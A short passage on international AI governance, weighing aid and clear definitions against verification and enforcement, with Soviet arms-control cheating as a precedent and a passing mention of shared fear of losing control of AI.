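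The managerial school's advice is still useful for states that want to comply but lack the means. Many countries would need money and engineers to run a chip registry or supervise a data centre, and clear definitions would prevent some disputes. But neither aid nor clear definitions would stop a government that had decided to cheat, as the Soviet Union did.

Downs and colleagues accept that states can cooperate deeply with little enforcement if something such as new technology, different prices or new ideas reduces their temptation to cheat. For AI, the most likely change of this kind is a shared fear of losing control of it. Leaders would then mainly need reassurance about their rivals. The Soviet scientists who thought the Americans were still making biological weapons had no way to find out, which is a strong reason not to skimp on verification even among states that want to comply.
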